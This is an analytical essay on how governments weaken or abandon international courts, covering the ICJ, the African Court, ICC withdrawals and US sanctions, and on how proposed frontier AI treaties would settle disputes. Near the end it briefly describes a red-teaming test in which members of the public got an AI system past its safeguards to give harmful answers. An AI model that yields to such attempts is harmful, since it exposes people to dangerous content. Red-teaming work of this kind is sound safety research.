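A court can also close without governments amending its treaty or leaving its seats empty, as happened earlier in Central America. In 1907 Costa Rica, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras and Nicaragua agreed to create the Central American Court of Justice under a treaty that was to last ten years. The court opened in 1908 with one judge from each country and could hear some complaints by individuals against governments.

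The court's most serious conflict began when Nicaragua gave the United States the right to build a canal across its territory and a naval base on the Gulf of Fonseca. Costa Rica and El Salvador sued Nicaragua, arguing that the agreement violated their rights. The judges ruled for Costa Rica in 1916 and El Salvador in 1917, but declined to declare the agreement void because the United States was not a member of the court. Nicaragua rejected both rulings, and the United States kept its rights to the canal and naval base.

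The treaty expired in 1918 because the five governments did not agree to extend it, so Nicaragua did not need the others to vote for abolition. We can't know whether the court would have survived with a permanent treaty, since it had just failed to enforce its two most important judgments. But its opponents would at least have had to act to close it.

An expiry date therefore has the same weakness as an expiring judge's term on a court with no holdover clause, except that it affects the whole court at once. It can still help founders who fear making a permanent mistake. Governments could keep some of that benefit by reviewing a court after ten years and letting it continue unless they agree to end it.

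### Is re-contracting a weak tool?

The African cases partly contradict Alter's earlier argument that renegotiating a court's treaty gives governments little leverage over judges. Kenya's partners rewrote a court's rules almost immediately, and SADC's leaders let a court close, which Alter had not thought a realistic option. Alter and colleagues accept that their cases conflict with the optimistic view, but add that most supposed attacks on international courts never go beyond criticism and that most treaty revisions have expanded courts' powers.

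Her argument holds up better as a claim about how judges respond to threats. The judges on all three courts ruled against governments even though they could see that the rulings would anger those governments. They told interviewers that they had to follow the law. Alter and colleagues also think the judges expected lawyers and regional officials to defend them. No government got the disputed rulings reversed, and Kenya eventually obeyed the ruling it had attacked.

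The ECOWAS Court and the East African court afterwards became more careful about the remedies they gave to people who won cases. The East African judges also declined to strike down amendments that they had found unlawful. But the East African court decided *Katabazi* less than a year after those amendments, which is hard to reconcile with a general retreat. Kenya's campaign seems to have had its most lasting effect through the deadline and the new appeal judges, neither of which depended on frightening the judges who had ruled against Kenya.

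## What can a state do to a court it cannot change?

A government that can't persuade other members to rewrite a court's rules can act alone by leaving, withholding money, punishing the judges or ignoring their rulings. Some of these moves don't require membership. The United States never joined the International Criminal Court and has no vote on its judges, budget or treaty, but in October 2026 it imposed financial sanctions on the entire court.

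### Leaving in the middle of a case

In April 1984 the United States tried to get out of the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction before Nicaragua could sue it. It had accepted that jurisdiction in a 1946 declaration, in which it promised to give six months' notice before ending its acceptance. On 6 April it announced that the declaration no longer covered disputes with Central American states, effective immediately. Nicaragua filed its case three days later.

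American lawyers argued that because Nicaragua's declaration had no notice period, Nicaragua could withdraw immediately, and so could the United States. The judges rejected this in November 1984. They held the United States to the six months' notice in its own declaration, and said that even a state that had set no period should give reasonable notice.

In October 1985 the United States gave notice that it was ending its declaration accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and the declaration lapsed in April 1986. The court still ruled against it that June in the case brought by Nicaragua, because withdrawing doesn't end a case that has already begun. But the court couldn't force the United States to comply. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance, and in 1991 a new Nicaraguan government dropped the case before the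 judges had set any compensation.

The American withdrawal left in force many treaties that send particular kinds of dispute to the court, including a friendship treaty that Iran later relied on. The United States has since ended some of those commitments too. Leaving a treaty usually doesn't let a state escape the case that provoked it, but it can prevent later ones. In 2005 the United States left a protocol on consular disputes after losing a case brought by Mexico on behalf of prisoners on death row. In 2018, on the day the court ordered it to exempt some humanitarian goods from its sanctions on Iran, it announced that it would end the friendship treaty.

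### Closing the door to individuals

A state can stop people from suing it at the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights and still remain a member. Once a state joins, other states and African intergovernmental organisations can bring cases against it. Individuals and campaign groups can sue it directly only if it files an extra declaration, which it can later withdraw.

Rwanda withdrew its declaration in February 2016, shortly before the court was due to hear a case brought by Victoire Ingabire, an opposition leader serving 15 years for offences that included denying the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi. Rwanda complained that the declaration had given a genocide convict a platform. Jamali and Faix (2023), in *Human Rights Litigation in Africa Under Attack*, think this was not the only reason, because other opponents of the government had brought cases about cancelled passports and the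 removal of presidential term limits.

The court's founding protocol has no rule on withdrawing a declaration, so the judges had to make one. In June 2016 they decided that Rwanda could withdraw its declaration, but only after a year's notice, and that pending cases would continue. In November 2017 they found that Rwanda had violated Ingabire's freedom of expression.

In late 2019 Tanzania, which hosts the court, also withdrew its declaration allowing individuals to sue it there. Scholars have linked the decision to a ruling on the death penalty, but the number of cases against Tanzania is at least as plausible a reason. In the figures Jamali and Faix cite, Tanzania was the defendant in 33 of the court's 76 finished cases and 105 of its 176 pending ones. Benin and Côte d'Ivoire withdrew their declarations in 2020. By 2023, 33 states had joined the court but only eight let individuals sue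 them there.

The judges don't seem to have backed down after Rwanda left, since they later ruled against it and, repeatedly, against Tanzania. The court did lose future cases. Tanzania's pending cases, which made up 60% of the total, could continue, but its citizens could not bring new ones once the notice period ended.

### Who is leaving the International Criminal Court?

A state that leaves the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's treaty, keeps more duties than one that withdraws a declaration.

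| What the state ends | Notice | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| General acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction | The period in the state's own declaration, or a reasonable time | Cases already filed |
| The declaration that lets individuals sue at the African Court | One year, a period the judges chose | Pending cases |
| Membership of the Rome Statute | One year after the UN Secretary-General receives notice | Jurisdiction over earlier crimes, cooperation in proceedings already under way, and unpaid contributions |

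These duties can matter, as they did for the Philippines, which left the court in March 2019 while prosecutors were looking into killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's "war on drugs". Duterte's lawyers argued that the court had lost jurisdiction because judges authorised the full investigation only in 2021, but the case went ahead and he is now on trial in The Hague. It helped that a later Philippine government was willing to arrest him.

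Four more governments announced in 2025 that they would leave the court. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, announced his country's withdrawal in April, while hosting the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, whom the court wants to try for alleged crimes in Gaza. Hungary's exit was due to take effect on 2 June 2026, but Orbán lost an election that April. Shortly before the deadline, the new parliament voted 133 to 37 to cancel the withdrawal (The New Indian Express, *Hungarian lawmakers vote to stop Orban-initiated ICC exit*). Gambia also cancelled its exit in 2017, after Yahya Jammeh lost power.

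The length of the notice period was decisive in Hungary. With six months' notice, Hungary would have left in December 2025, and the new government would have had to join again. Coalitional drift, usually seen as a danger to courts, can help them when the notice period is long enough for a new government to take office before the withdrawal takes effect.

The military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in September 2025 that they were leaving the International Criminal Court with immediate effect. The court's treaty doesn't allow that, because a withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice. The three governments gave notice only in June 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Sahel Countries’ Withdrawal From ICC Betrays Victims* (2026), so they will remain members until June 2027. The court has been investigating crimes in Mali since 2013 and has convicted two people.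 It will keep jurisdiction over crimes committed in the three countries before they leave, as Associated Press' *Niger becomes the third country to leave the International Criminal Court* (2026) notes in Niger's case.

In July 2026 the United States began urging members of the International Criminal Court to leave. Van den Berg's *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* reports that Venezuela, Chad, Nauru and Tajikistan have since begun withdrawing. This brings the number of members in the process of leaving to seven out of 125.

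The American campaign cannot be credited with all four withdrawals. Xinhua's *Venezuela announces withdrawal from International Criminal Court* (2026) records that Venezuela's National Assembly had already voted to leave in December 2025, and the court has been investigating the government's crackdown on protesters. The court had criticised Tajikistan in March 2026 for not arresting the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, during a visit. Chad complained that nine of 13 investigations involved African countries, according to Xinhua's *Chad announces withdrawal from International Criminal Court* (2026). African governments made the same objection long before the American campaign.

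A departing government also gives up its vote on judges and the budget. If the most hostile members leave, the remaining members may protect the court better than before. But people in the departing countries can no longer turn to the court over crimes committed after the withdrawal takes effect, unless the Security Council refers the situation or the suspect comes from a country that is still a member.

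### Withholding money

A government can weaken a court that depends on yearly contributions by paying late, and a group of governments can weaken it by holding its budget flat. A flat budget is easy to overlook because no government has to defend a cut in public, but if the court's costs rise by 3% a year, it loses about a quarter of its purchasing power in ten years.

The political scientist Courtney Hillebrecht thinks budget restrictions can do "irreparable harm", even though withdrawals look worse. E-International Relations' *Saving the International Justice Regime*, a review of her book of the same name, agrees that scholars probably miss many of these restrictions because the evidence is in annual financial reports. The reviewer adds that Hillebrecht doesn't say how often they happen, and nobody else seems to have a good count.

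Hillebrecht's main example is the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which screens complaints before they can reach the Inter-American Court. In 2016 it was so short of money that it expected to lose about 40% of its staff. Some states then tried to restrict individuals' ability to start complaints. In her account, campaign groups and a few supportive governments kept the system going. The shortage of money had given its critics an opportunity to demand other changes, much as the lack of judges did in southern Africa.

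The Caribbean Court of Justice does not depend on yearly contributions from its member states. Before it opened in 2005, the Caribbean Development Bank raised $100 million for a trust fund on behalf of those states, which were to repay the bank. The fund pays for the court's running costs and for the commission that appoints its judges. A government that misses a repayment is in arrears to a bank it may need for other loans, while the judges still receive their salaries. A board of trustees manages the money. Its members come from regional bodies such as the University of the West Indies and associations of bankers, accountants and lawyers.

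The fund protects the court only as long as its investment returns keep up with its spending. Suppose a $100 million fund earns 4% a year after inflation. It can spend $4 million a year forever. If the court takes on more cases and spends $6 million a year, the fund will run out after 28 years. If markets fall by 30% in the first year, sustainable spending drops to $2.8 million a year. The trustees would then have to cut spending or ask governments for more money, which could come with conditions.

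Cost is a bigger obstacle for larger courts. The International Criminal Court has asked its members for €195.3 million for 2027. To cover that each year from a fund earning 4%, it would need almost €4.9 billion up front. Founders who are unsure whether a court will be useful may not want to commit so much money, and they would lose the chance to limit wasteful spending later.

An endowment also does not oblige governments to use the court. The Caribbean Court has its seat in Trinidad and Tobago, which still sends its final domestic appeals to the Privy Council in London.

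### Sanctions on judges

The United States has tried to change what the International Criminal Court does by putting pressure on the people who work there. On 6 February 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14203, which allows sanctions over any effort to investigate or prosecute "protected persons". National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* explains that the term covers Americans, as well as citizens and lawful residents of American allies, including Israel, that have not consented to the court's jurisdiction.

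By August 2026 the sanctions covered nine of the court's 18 judges, including its president, Tomoko Akane. They also covered both deputy prosecutors, the former chief prosecutor Karim Khan and a senior trial lawyer, according to Associated Press' *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president* (2026). The United States freezes any assets the sanctioned people have under its jurisdiction, bans them and their families from entering the country and forbids Americans to do business with them.

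After the United States sanctioned Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court in The Hague, she lost her credit cards and Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her. According to UA.News' *ICC judge Prost calls US sanctions pressure futile*, she told CBC that she and other judges had also lost access to their Google, iCloud and Amazon accounts. American companies must comply with the sanctions, and European banks often do too, because a bank that helps a sanctioned person may lose its own access to the American financial system.

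The Rome Statute bans second terms for judges and lets only member states remove them, but it does not protect them from punishment by outside governments. Because the court makes its judges' votes public, a government can choose whom to punish based on how they voted. On 15 December 2025, the court's appeals judges rejected an Israeli bid to block the Gaza investigation. Three days later, the United States sanctioned two of them, Gocha Lordkipanidze of Georgia and Erdenebalsuren Damdin of Mongolia. Common Dreams' *ICC Slams New US Sanctions on Judges as 'Flagrant Attack'* quotes the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, citing their votes with the majority as one reason for the sanctions.

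On 9 October 2026 the United States put the court itself on the sanctions list. The Treasury issued four licences that allow some dealings to continue. The broadest covers salaries, contributions from member states and contracts for services, and expires on 7 April 2027. Employees don't go on the list just because they work for the court.

Even with the licences in force, some banks refuse to handle the court's payments. Osvaldo Zavala Giler, the court's registrar and chief administrator, told the member states in December that the banks thought the risk was too high and weren't necessarily following a legal ban, according to ABC Color's *La CPI pide una “solución bancaria soberana” ante rechazo por bancos* (2026). The court had received more than 95% of its contributions for 2026, many of them early, but had trouble moving the money. A trust fund like the Caribbean Court's wouldn't have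 solved that, because a fund also needs banks.

### What the court has done about it

Court officials had begun to prepare before October. Outlook India's *US Imposes Sanctions On ICC Hours After Former Judge Wins Nobel* reports that they moved some office computers from Microsoft software to open-source alternatives. By December the court had finished moving to a new digital working system and was making similar changes to its financial systems and medical insurance. Zavala Giler asked governments to pay early again in 2027.

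Banking is harder to replace than software. Amnesty International and the International Federation for Human Rights want the court to have an account at the European Central Bank, whose statute allows it to deal with international organisations. They also want publicly owned European banks with little American business to serve sanctioned officials, according to Common Dreams' *Human Rights Groups Demand EU Protect ICC From ‘Financial Strangulation’ by Trump*. Both proposals would require European governments to accept some risk of American retaliation.

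Opponents of the sanctions have also turned to American courts. Prost and two other judges sued in June 2026, and Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) reports that the organization and three other groups sued in August. In the judges' case, federal judge Jesse Furman ruled that Trump had the authority to issue the sanctions order, but let their claims against Rubio continue. According to JNS's *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions*, Furman called the sanctions a sharp departure from American tradition, but one that his court was "not free to second-guess". In a separate case, he ruled that the US Constitution protects people who want to submit evidence to the ICC.

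### The American objection

The American government says the court exceeds its powers when it pursues citizens of countries that never joined. This objection rests on a serious principle, that a treaty normally can't bind a state that hasn't accepted it. The usual reply is that any country can try foreigners for crimes committed on its soil, and that it shares this power with the court when it joins. Afghanistan joined in 2003, so American soldiers there could fall under the court's jurisdiction without American consent.

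The reply seems persuasive for Afghanistan. It is more disputed for Gaza, because states disagree about whether Palestine, which joined the court in 2015, is a state. Prost points out that the United States can keep its citizens out of the court by genuinely investigating the allegations itself, since the court acts only when national authorities don't.

The United States hopes to win concessions before the main licence runs out in April. It wants the court to give up investigating Americans and citizens of allied countries, even for crimes on a member's territory. A formal exemption would require amending the Rome Statute, and seven-eighths of the members, or 110 of 125, would have to ratify the change. Sixteen members could therefore block it, and the European Union alone has 27. But judges and prosecutors could give the United States much of what it wants without an amendment by closing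 the cases.

### Did any ruling change?

No public evidence shows that the sanctions have changed a judge's vote. Six of the court's judges were under sanctions when it ruled against Israel in December 2025. In September 2026 the deputy prosecutor, Nazhat Shameem Khan, told CNN that her office had taken no steps to withdraw the warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, according to Tehran Times' *ICC refuses to withdraw arrest warrant against Netanyahu* (2026). Two Israeli appeals were still pending.

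One decision after the October sanctions did go the way Washington wanted. Judges formally closed the inquiry into alleged crimes by American troops in Afghanistan, saying prosecutors had not shown that they could investigate effectively beyond their separate case against the Taliban. The Times of Israel's *Judges close part of ICC Afghanistan investigations* reports that prosecutors have appealed.

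The decision is weak evidence that sanctions worked, although its timing looks suspicious. The inquiry into American troops had been dormant since 2021, earlier in 2026 the judges had ordered prosecutors to split the Afghan investigation, and the same decision closed an inquiry into a branch of Islamic State. But closing a dormant inquiry is also a concession that frightened judges might make, because they give up so little. A judge who thought the legal arguments were evenly balanced could have let the sanctions tip her decision without admitting it.

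The inquiry's history raises a similar question about prosecutors. In 2020 the first Trump administration sanctioned the chief prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda. President Biden lifted those sanctions in April 2021, and that September her successor, Karim Khan, stopped giving priority to the allegations against American forces, citing limited resources. His explanation was reasonable, but the decision also spared the court another conflict with the United States.

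Sanctions may also have made the court more secretive. In May 2026 a source told Haaretz that the prosecutor had requested sealed warrants for two Israeli ministers, Bezalel Smotrich and Itamar Ben-Gvir. The law professor Eliav Lieblich says in a repost of the article, Ya Libnan's *ICC Prosecutor seeks arrest warrants for Ben-Gvir, Smotrich, other Israeli officials* (2026), that sanctions had tipped the balance against publishing warrants. The court denied issuing any new ones, according to JNS's *ICC denies issuing secret warrants against Israeli officials*, but this doesn't rule out that prosecutors had requested them. Secrecy can also help police catch a suspect, so fear of sanctions isn't the only possible explanation.

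Karim Khan's dismissal in July 2026 was a separate matter. Eichner (2026), in *ICC removes prosecutor who sought Netanyahu arrest warrant*, reports that the member states removed him over allegations of sexual misconduct, which he denies.

A better test would compare sanctioned judges with the others. Those already sanctioned have less left to lose, although the United States could offer to lift the restrictions. The others could still lose access to their bank accounts. If the sanctions work by deterrence, judges not yet sanctioned should become more cautious in cases about Americans and Israelis, and change less in cases about, say, Sudan. There have been too few such rulings to tell whether this has happened.

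### Ignoring the court

A government can ignore a ruling without giving notice. Hungary received Netanyahu in April 2025 although, as a member of the International Criminal Court, it had a duty to arrest him. Tajikistan, also a member, received Putin that October. The court could only criticise Tajikistan and leave the matter to the other members. Tajikistan then gave notice that it would leave the court.

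Judges may worry more about disobedience than about formal measures such as an override, partly because a single unhappy defendant can disobey alone. Kilroy's finding that the European Court of Justice responded more to the threat of disobedience than to the threat of an override fits this explanation.

Disobedience can also harm a court more than an override does. Governments that change a law after a ruling still accept that the court was entitled to interpret the old one, but when a government ignores a ruling, others learn that they can do the same. In the earlier example, judges who valued a successful bold ruling at 10, a failed one at zero and a cautious one at 6 turned cautious once the risk of failure reached 40%. If disobedience also damages the court's authority, so that judges value a failed bold ruling at −5, they turn cautious at about 27%.

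Another reason is that judges can consider whether a government will obey a ruling and still have a clear conscience. A judge who softens a ruling to keep her credit card knows she is doing wrong, but one who softens it because the government would otherwise ignore it can tell herself, perhaps rightly, that she is getting the victim something instead of nothing.

The Afghan case is an unusually open example of how governments seem able to influence a court by making it clear in advance that they won't help. In April 2019, a week after the United States revoked Bensouda's visa, three judges refused to let her open the investigation. They accepted that there was a reasonable basis to believe that crimes had occurred, but thought an investigation would not serve the interests of justice, partly because states were unlikely to cooperate. The appeals judges unanimously reversed the decision in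 March 2020, and Prost, who was one of them, was still being punished for it six years later.

Fear of disobedience has limits too, because judges can be bolder when a ruling does some good without the defendant's cooperation. The judges who approved warrants for Putin and Netanyahu must have known that neither man's government would hand him over. But a warrant can still restrict a suspect's travel, since he has to avoid countries that might arrest him, and Lieblich says this has happened to Netanyahu.

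### Reach and independence

These moves threaten independence only if a judge expects to suffer for how she decides. Rwanda's withdrawal took effect regardless of what the judges did in Ingabire's case, and Venezuela's will take effect regardless of how judges treat its officials. Exits like these shrink a court's reach. A threat to leave can undermine a court's independence if it comes before a ruling and its judges badly want to keep that member. The Strasbourg court's restraint towards established democracies may be an example.

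Withholding money is harder to classify. A general shortage slows every case without pushing judges toward a particular ruling, but a large contributor can promise to pay once a particular investigation ends. An endowment removes that bargaining power, but it doesn't help a court whose banks are afraid to serve it.

The American sanctions are the most direct attack on independence, because Washington has punished judges for particular votes and offered relief in return for different decisions. So far the sanctions have done more visible damage to the court's ability to function than to its willingness to rule against Washington's wishes. The court might be unable to pay its staff in April 2027, even if its judges have not given way.

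Disobedience leaves a court's budget and membership intact, but it may influence what judges write more than any other pressure from states. It is also the hardest pressure to prevent through court design, because no rule on terms, appointments or funding can guarantee that a government will carry out a judgment.

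## How would proposed agreements on frontier AI settle disputes?

Researchers who propose treaties on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) have written much more about detecting violations than about who should judge them. The most detailed draft leaves disputes to a council of governments. Neither that draft nor three other recent works on AI agreements contains a plan for a standing court.

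### A council of two

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted the full text of a treaty. They think that AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks could cause human extinction. Their treaty would ban training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

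Under Article XI, a state that suspects another of breaking the treaty notifies the accused state, the Director-General and the Executive Council, which governs the agreement. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. Scher and colleagues borrowed much of this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows up to ten days for an answer. They shortened the deadline because AI changes quickly.

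If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the Council can have technical staff gather documents and hold closed sessions, then decide whether there was a violation. It can demand extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks on AI projects to military strikes. Scher and colleagues hope the deadlines are short enough that governments will wait for a ruling before attacking anyone.

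The Executive Council's members are governments, so it is not an independent court. Their diplomats vote as instructed, whereas a judge with a fixed term can rule against her own country and stay in office. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, the states most likely to accuse each other.

With only two members, the Council needs both votes for either a majority or unanimity, so it could find against the United States only if the United States voted for the finding. Article XI doesn't require an accused member to stand aside. If it did, the other member would judge its main rival alone. Losing governments had a similar veto under GATT.

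The Council can also amend the treaty by consensus, while other members can only make recommendations. If the treaty had a court, the Council would not override a ruling that fell between the readings preferred by the United States and China. If both countries wanted to move the law in the same direction, they could do so over every other member's objection.

The draft's rule on inspections also favours the Council's members. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection demanded by one state goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it. The draft requires the whole Council to agree, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would still have its own intelligence services, and the draft forbids states from interfering with satellites and other remote monitoring.

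Scher and colleagues defend the Council because it reflects where power lies, and because a treaty is easier to adapt if few states have to agree. No judge could force either country to give up its chips, which is a reason to let the two governments decide how to respond to a violation. But someone else could still decide whether a violation occurred. Even Posner and Yoo, who favour tribunals that depend on the parties, want an arbitrator whom both sides accept.

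The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets states take a dispute to the International Court of Justice if both sides agree, and lets its governing bodies ask the court for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises them to. Scher and colleagues mention referral to the court in their commentary, but Article XI of their proposed agreement provides for neither referral nor advisory opinions. The court would therefore need some other basis for hearing a case, and neither the United States nor China accepts its general compulsory jurisdiction.

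### Who decides under other agreements?

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty but no procedure for settling disputes. The treaty would require audits of models above a computing threshold and rely on AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make its developer pause.

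Disputes seem likely because each institute may get full access only to models developed in its own country, and the others would have to accept its results. If the American institute approved an American model that experts in China considered too dangerous, nobody would have the authority to decide between them. A government could also replace the head of its own institute after an unwelcome finding, as governments sometimes do with judges after unwelcome rulings.

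*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, comes closer to proposing a tribunal. It recommends binding mediation and arbitration for governments, companies, research institutions and the public. Article XI, by contrast, allows only states to raise a concern, so a company ordered to hand over its chips could not use it to challenge the order.

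The report names the WTO's dispute settlement system as a model. But when the report came out in November 2025, the WTO's Appellate Body had had no judges for five years. AI arbitration could fail in the same way unless its founders decide who appoints the arbitrators and what happens when a government objects.

Some governments have already signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024), which Scholefield and colleagues note is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. States that disagree about its meaning must seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice, which can include the meeting of all the parties. The convention gives no court compulsory jurisdiction over these disputes. The European Court of Human Rights, also part of the Council of Europe, can still hear individuals' complaints about AI if they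 concern rights in the European Convention on Human Rights.

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed the year before. The founders include China, Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and ten African countries, among others. Iran, Vietnam, Brunei, Togo and Sudan signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). None of these accounts names the United States as a member.

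*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes the new body as an independent intergovernmental organisation. That description covers its legal status but leaves open whether anyone in it could rule against a member. Xinhua's short news report mentions no procedure for disputes, though a report of that length could easily omit one.

### Four cases for the judges

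Suppose governments adopted the treaty by Scher and colleagues and added a court. One state might accuse another of training a model above the limit on a declared cluster of 1,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, that ran for 30 days. Chips rarely work at full speed. The cluster would have performed about 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations at 40% of its maximum speed, just over the limit, but about 0.91 × 10²⁴ at 35%, just under it.

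The judges would need the cluster's logs, its electricity records and an expert who could tell whether anyone had altered them. They would also need a rule about which computation to count. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether to count only a model's initial training or also later improvements and the computation it uses when running. Without a clear rule, a developer could split one long run in two and claim that each half was legal.

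A court might also have to decide whether a state had lawfully refused an inspection. The draft gives a government 24 hours to let inspectors in and allows at most 20 of these inspections in its territory each year. Both the state being inspected and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspection team.

Suppose a government turns inspectors away from a military base because it has not approved any of them. Judges could settle much of the case from documents, such as the Council's decision, the times of the messages and the list of approved inspectors. They would find it harder to tell whether the government had acted in good faith. It might have good reason to suspect an inspector of spying, but a state that can reject every inspector can block inspections entirely.

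The most dangerous dispute would arise if one country disabled another's data centre because it believed the other was about to develop superintelligence there. The draft allows such an attack if the attacker has credible evidence and the action is necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the attacker should first try other measures, such as sanctions. The Council reviews every such action afterwards, and a court could do the same.

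The judges would need to know what the attacker knew at the time, how soon it expected the danger to arrive, what else it had tried, and whether the attack had harmed civilians. They could find that the attacker was wrong about the data centre but had good reason for its belief. Their ruling would help determine whether retaliation was allowed, because the draft forbids retaliation against a measured Protective Action.

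Such attacks also raise a legal problem. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to a state that suffers an armed attack. Governments and lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike earlier, and training an AI system is very different from the usual examples. The draft also permits action against countries that never joined the treaty and so never accepted its rules.

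Fourth, the parties might disagree about whether it was safe to raise the limit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers several conditions for raising it, including progress in making AI systems resistant to misuse. Evidence of such progress can be unreliable. In one test that Finke describes, people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

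Judges could check whether developers had run the tests a treaty required. They would be less able to judge whether a system that passed was safe, since the British institute itself has warned that current evaluations can't certify safety. A treaty could leave that judgement to scientists, but governments might then fight over who chose the scientists.

### Two indispensable members

Most international courts can survive the loss of any one member, but an AI court might not, because so few countries can build the most advanced systems. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Limits on only one of the two countries would therefore achieve little, and judges would know that a ruling against either could end the agreement. The Strasbourg court seems to have become more restrained towards states whose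 support it needs, and an AI court would have a stronger reason for restraint.

Distrust between the two countries might also make a neutral judge more useful to them, as in the Rio Grande dispute. But recent American policy suggests Washington would be reluctant to accept one. In autumn 2026 the United States put the International Criminal Court on its sanctions list and again blocked WTO members from starting to choose appeal judges. China accepts binding appeals in some trade disputes through the MPIA, the substitute for the Appellate Body, but in 2016 it rejected an arbitral ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. China's support for an AI organisation in Shanghai doesn't show that it would let foreign judges rule on Chinese AI laboratories.

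These disputes are an imperfect guide to AI agreements, because a government might accept more intrusion if it thought a rival's AI could kill its own citizens. Finke argues that fear of nuclear war led states to accept inspections they might otherwise have considered too expensive or too threatening to their sovereignty. By the same reasoning, support for an AI court could fade if governments became less afraid.

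### Secret evidence

An accusation of illegal training might rest on satellite images, intercepted messages or an informant inside a laboratory. Intelligence agencies often share such material on condition that the recipient doesn't pass it on without permission. Scher and colleagues note that this condition can keep the material even from oversight bodies, so it might keep the material from judges too. Judges can't test an accusation without seeing the evidence, and if only they see it, the accused government has to answer evidence it hasn't seen.

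The accused would also have secrets to protect. To prove that a training run was legal, a company might have to reveal how it trains its models, which its competitors would want to know. Under the draft, inspectors pass on only what is relevant to the treaty, but the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives. Other members have no such guarantee, so a smaller country could face an accusation from a state that knew far more about the case.

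### Rules that change during a case

A hidden cluster of 10,000 of the chips in the earlier example would reach 10²⁴ operations in less than three days, so the run could be over before the accused government's five days to explain itself had passed. The International Court of Justice took a month to issue its emergency order in Nicaragua's case against the United States, which is fast for an international court.

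The limit may not last long either. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the threshold for regulating models anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Some researchers want to revise such thresholds every couple of months, because better methods let developers get the same abilities from less computation.

Frequent revision makes sense for safety, but it also gives governments a way to influence a case. Under the draft, the technical body can change definitions unless the Council vetoes the change. If the United States and China both wanted to protect a government on trial, they could support a definition that made its conduct legal. The NAFTA governments did something similar when they issued a binding interpretation while *Loewen* was under way. A treaty could prevent this by applying the rules in force when the training run took place.

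### Leaving before the ruling

Governments may also want to leave an AI treaty sooner than other treaties. Finke expects their views on AI's risks and benefits to change faster than their views on other policies, and thinks they will be more likely to break an agreement if they have no plausible way to leave it. He recommends letting a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

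He bases the notice period on how quickly a country outside the treaty could catch up. If such a country got enough chips to match the biggest training run the treaty allows, it would still have to build a data centre for them, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. With about four months' notice, members could leave in time to stay ahead, but a longer period could keep them bound by the limit while the outsider overtook them.

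| Agreement | Notice a state must give |
|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days |
| Finke's recommendation | 4 months |
| START, the 1991 US–Soviet nuclear treaty | 6 months |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 1 year |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | 1 year |
| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | 2 years |

Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites. The calculation also depends on members being unable to reliably predict or prevent an outsider's progress. Construction could also speed up, which would call for an even shorter period. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

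Scher and colleagues worry more about a state that withdraws. Under their proposed agreement, the state would have to remove its large clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory, or make them permanently unusable, during a twelve-month notice period. Even after leaving, it could face Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence.

Four months would rarely be long enough for a court to hear a complicated case. A government that expected to lose could give notice of withdrawal when the case began and leave before the judgment. The treaty could let the court decide pending cases after a member leaves, as other treaties do, but the judges would then be asking a former member to obey a limit that no longer applied to it.

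A court would also have trouble reviewing a state's reasons for leaving. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state may withdraw "if it decides" that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. This wording is common in arms control treaties and leaves the decision largely to the state. North Korea left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 2003 under a similar clause, and many governments still don't recognise its withdrawal.

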